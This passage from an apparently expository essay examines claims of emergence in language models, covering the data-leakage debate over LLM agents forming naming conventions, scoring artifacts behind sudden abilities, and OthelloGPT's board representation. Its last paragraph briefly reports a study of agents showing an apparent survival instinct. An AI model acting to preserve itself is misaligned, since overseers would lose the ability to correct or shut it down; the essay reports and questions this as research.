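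Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may have been reproducing published research. Data leakage means testing a model on material from its training data, which probably included much of the large economics and sociology literature on games of this kind. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice that had just matched. Many also predicted that the whole game would end in agreement.

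They also object that the simulation code limits an agent to the matched letter after a success, so repeating it is trivial. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that this rule is a standard part of the game and that agreement within pairs is not agreement across a group. If every pair kept the first letter it matched on, different pairs would keep different letters. Flint Ashery and colleagues also asked the models how many opponents they faced, and every answer was one. The prediction of agreement therefore seems to have been about two players, not a population.

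The models' advice would not be enough to produce a convention. Suppose 12 agents play Q and 12 play M, and each repeats its letter after a match and switches after a mismatch. Matched pairs keep their letters and mismatched pairs swap them, so there will always be 12 of each. To agree, the agents have to use more of their history than the last result, as the Llama agents did after two failures.

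Flint Ashery and colleagues add that if the agents had been reciting a known outcome, they would not have let a committed minority overturn it, and that the preferred letters varied between models. Both points are good replies to the suggestion that the models were repeating a published result. Llama 3.1, for example, would not have learned from a paper on coordination games to favour M over Q after two failures.

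The preference for M must still come partly from training, because the asymmetry is in the model's responses. The convention arises when many agents with the same small asymmetry interact. The disagreement is partly about whether leakage means remembering the experiment or having learned anything relevant from text.

A model that recognises the game when asked does not necessarily use this knowledge when it plays, but it is hard to rule out that it does. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game with unusual symbols would help, and *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) notes that leaked test material can raise scores even after paraphrase or translation. Barrie and Törnberg consider the problem intractable without strict control over the training data. They also acknowledge that research affects people in a similar way, since economics students reach the textbook outcome in such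 games more often than others do.

### What a claim of emergence has to show

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) criticise a different use of "emergent", which many researchers apply to an ability that appears suddenly as models grow. In one well-known case, a model with 6 billion adjustable connections solved 1 per cent of three-digit additions, one with 13 billion solved 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion solved 80 per cent.

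Such a jump may come from the way researchers score the answers. If an answer has four digits and the model gets each right independently, it needs about 32 per cent accuracy per digit to get 1 per cent of whole answers right, about 53 per cent to get 8 per cent right, and about 95 per cent to get 80 per cent right. Accuracy per digit therefore rises much more gradually than the share of correct answers.

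Krakauer and colleagues ask for evidence of a new organisation inside the network. Engineers can calculate how water flows from its pressure and volume, without following each molecule. Anyone claiming emergence should likewise identify a few internal variables that predict the behaviour without tracking millions of separate connections. This test of whether the system allows a simpler description differs from Bedau's, which was whether anyone could derive a result from the rules without simulation.

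They also distinguish two sources of complex behaviour. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as crystals, it arises from simple parts that follow simple rules. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains and language models, much of it comes from a complex environment or from training data. They accept that emergence can occur in both, but they would hardly call a behaviour emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. The more knowledge about the world the training text contains, the less of a model's behaviour needs to be explained by emergence.

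The best answer to this argument comes from OthelloGPT, which the argument's proponents discuss themselves. Researchers trained this network only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, although nobody had shown it a board or rewarded it for tracking one. The training target specified which moves it should predict but not how to predict them, just as Avida's reward table specified EQU but not the programs that performed it. Even if a behaviour counts as programmed because training rewarded it, it is still an open question whether the organisation behind it was programmed too.

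Krakauer and colleagues consider OthelloGPT a possible but uncertain case of emergence. A later study described its board representation as a large "bag of heuristics", which is less compact than a proper model of the game. Krakauer and colleagues also find only weak evidence that the network uses this representation to choose its moves. These doubts are reasonable, and experimenters can address them by altering the representation and checking whether the predicted moves change accordingly.

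The conventions among agents come closer to meeting their standard, because the share of agents using each letter gives a simple description of the group's state. Flint Ashery and colleagues define emergence as group-wide coordination that arises from local interactions without central control, so their claim does not require new organisation inside each model. A survival instinct would have to be inside the model, but Masumori and Ikegami recorded only what the agents did and wrote. They recommend analysing the networks themselves to find out whether the agents form real goals or only match patterns.
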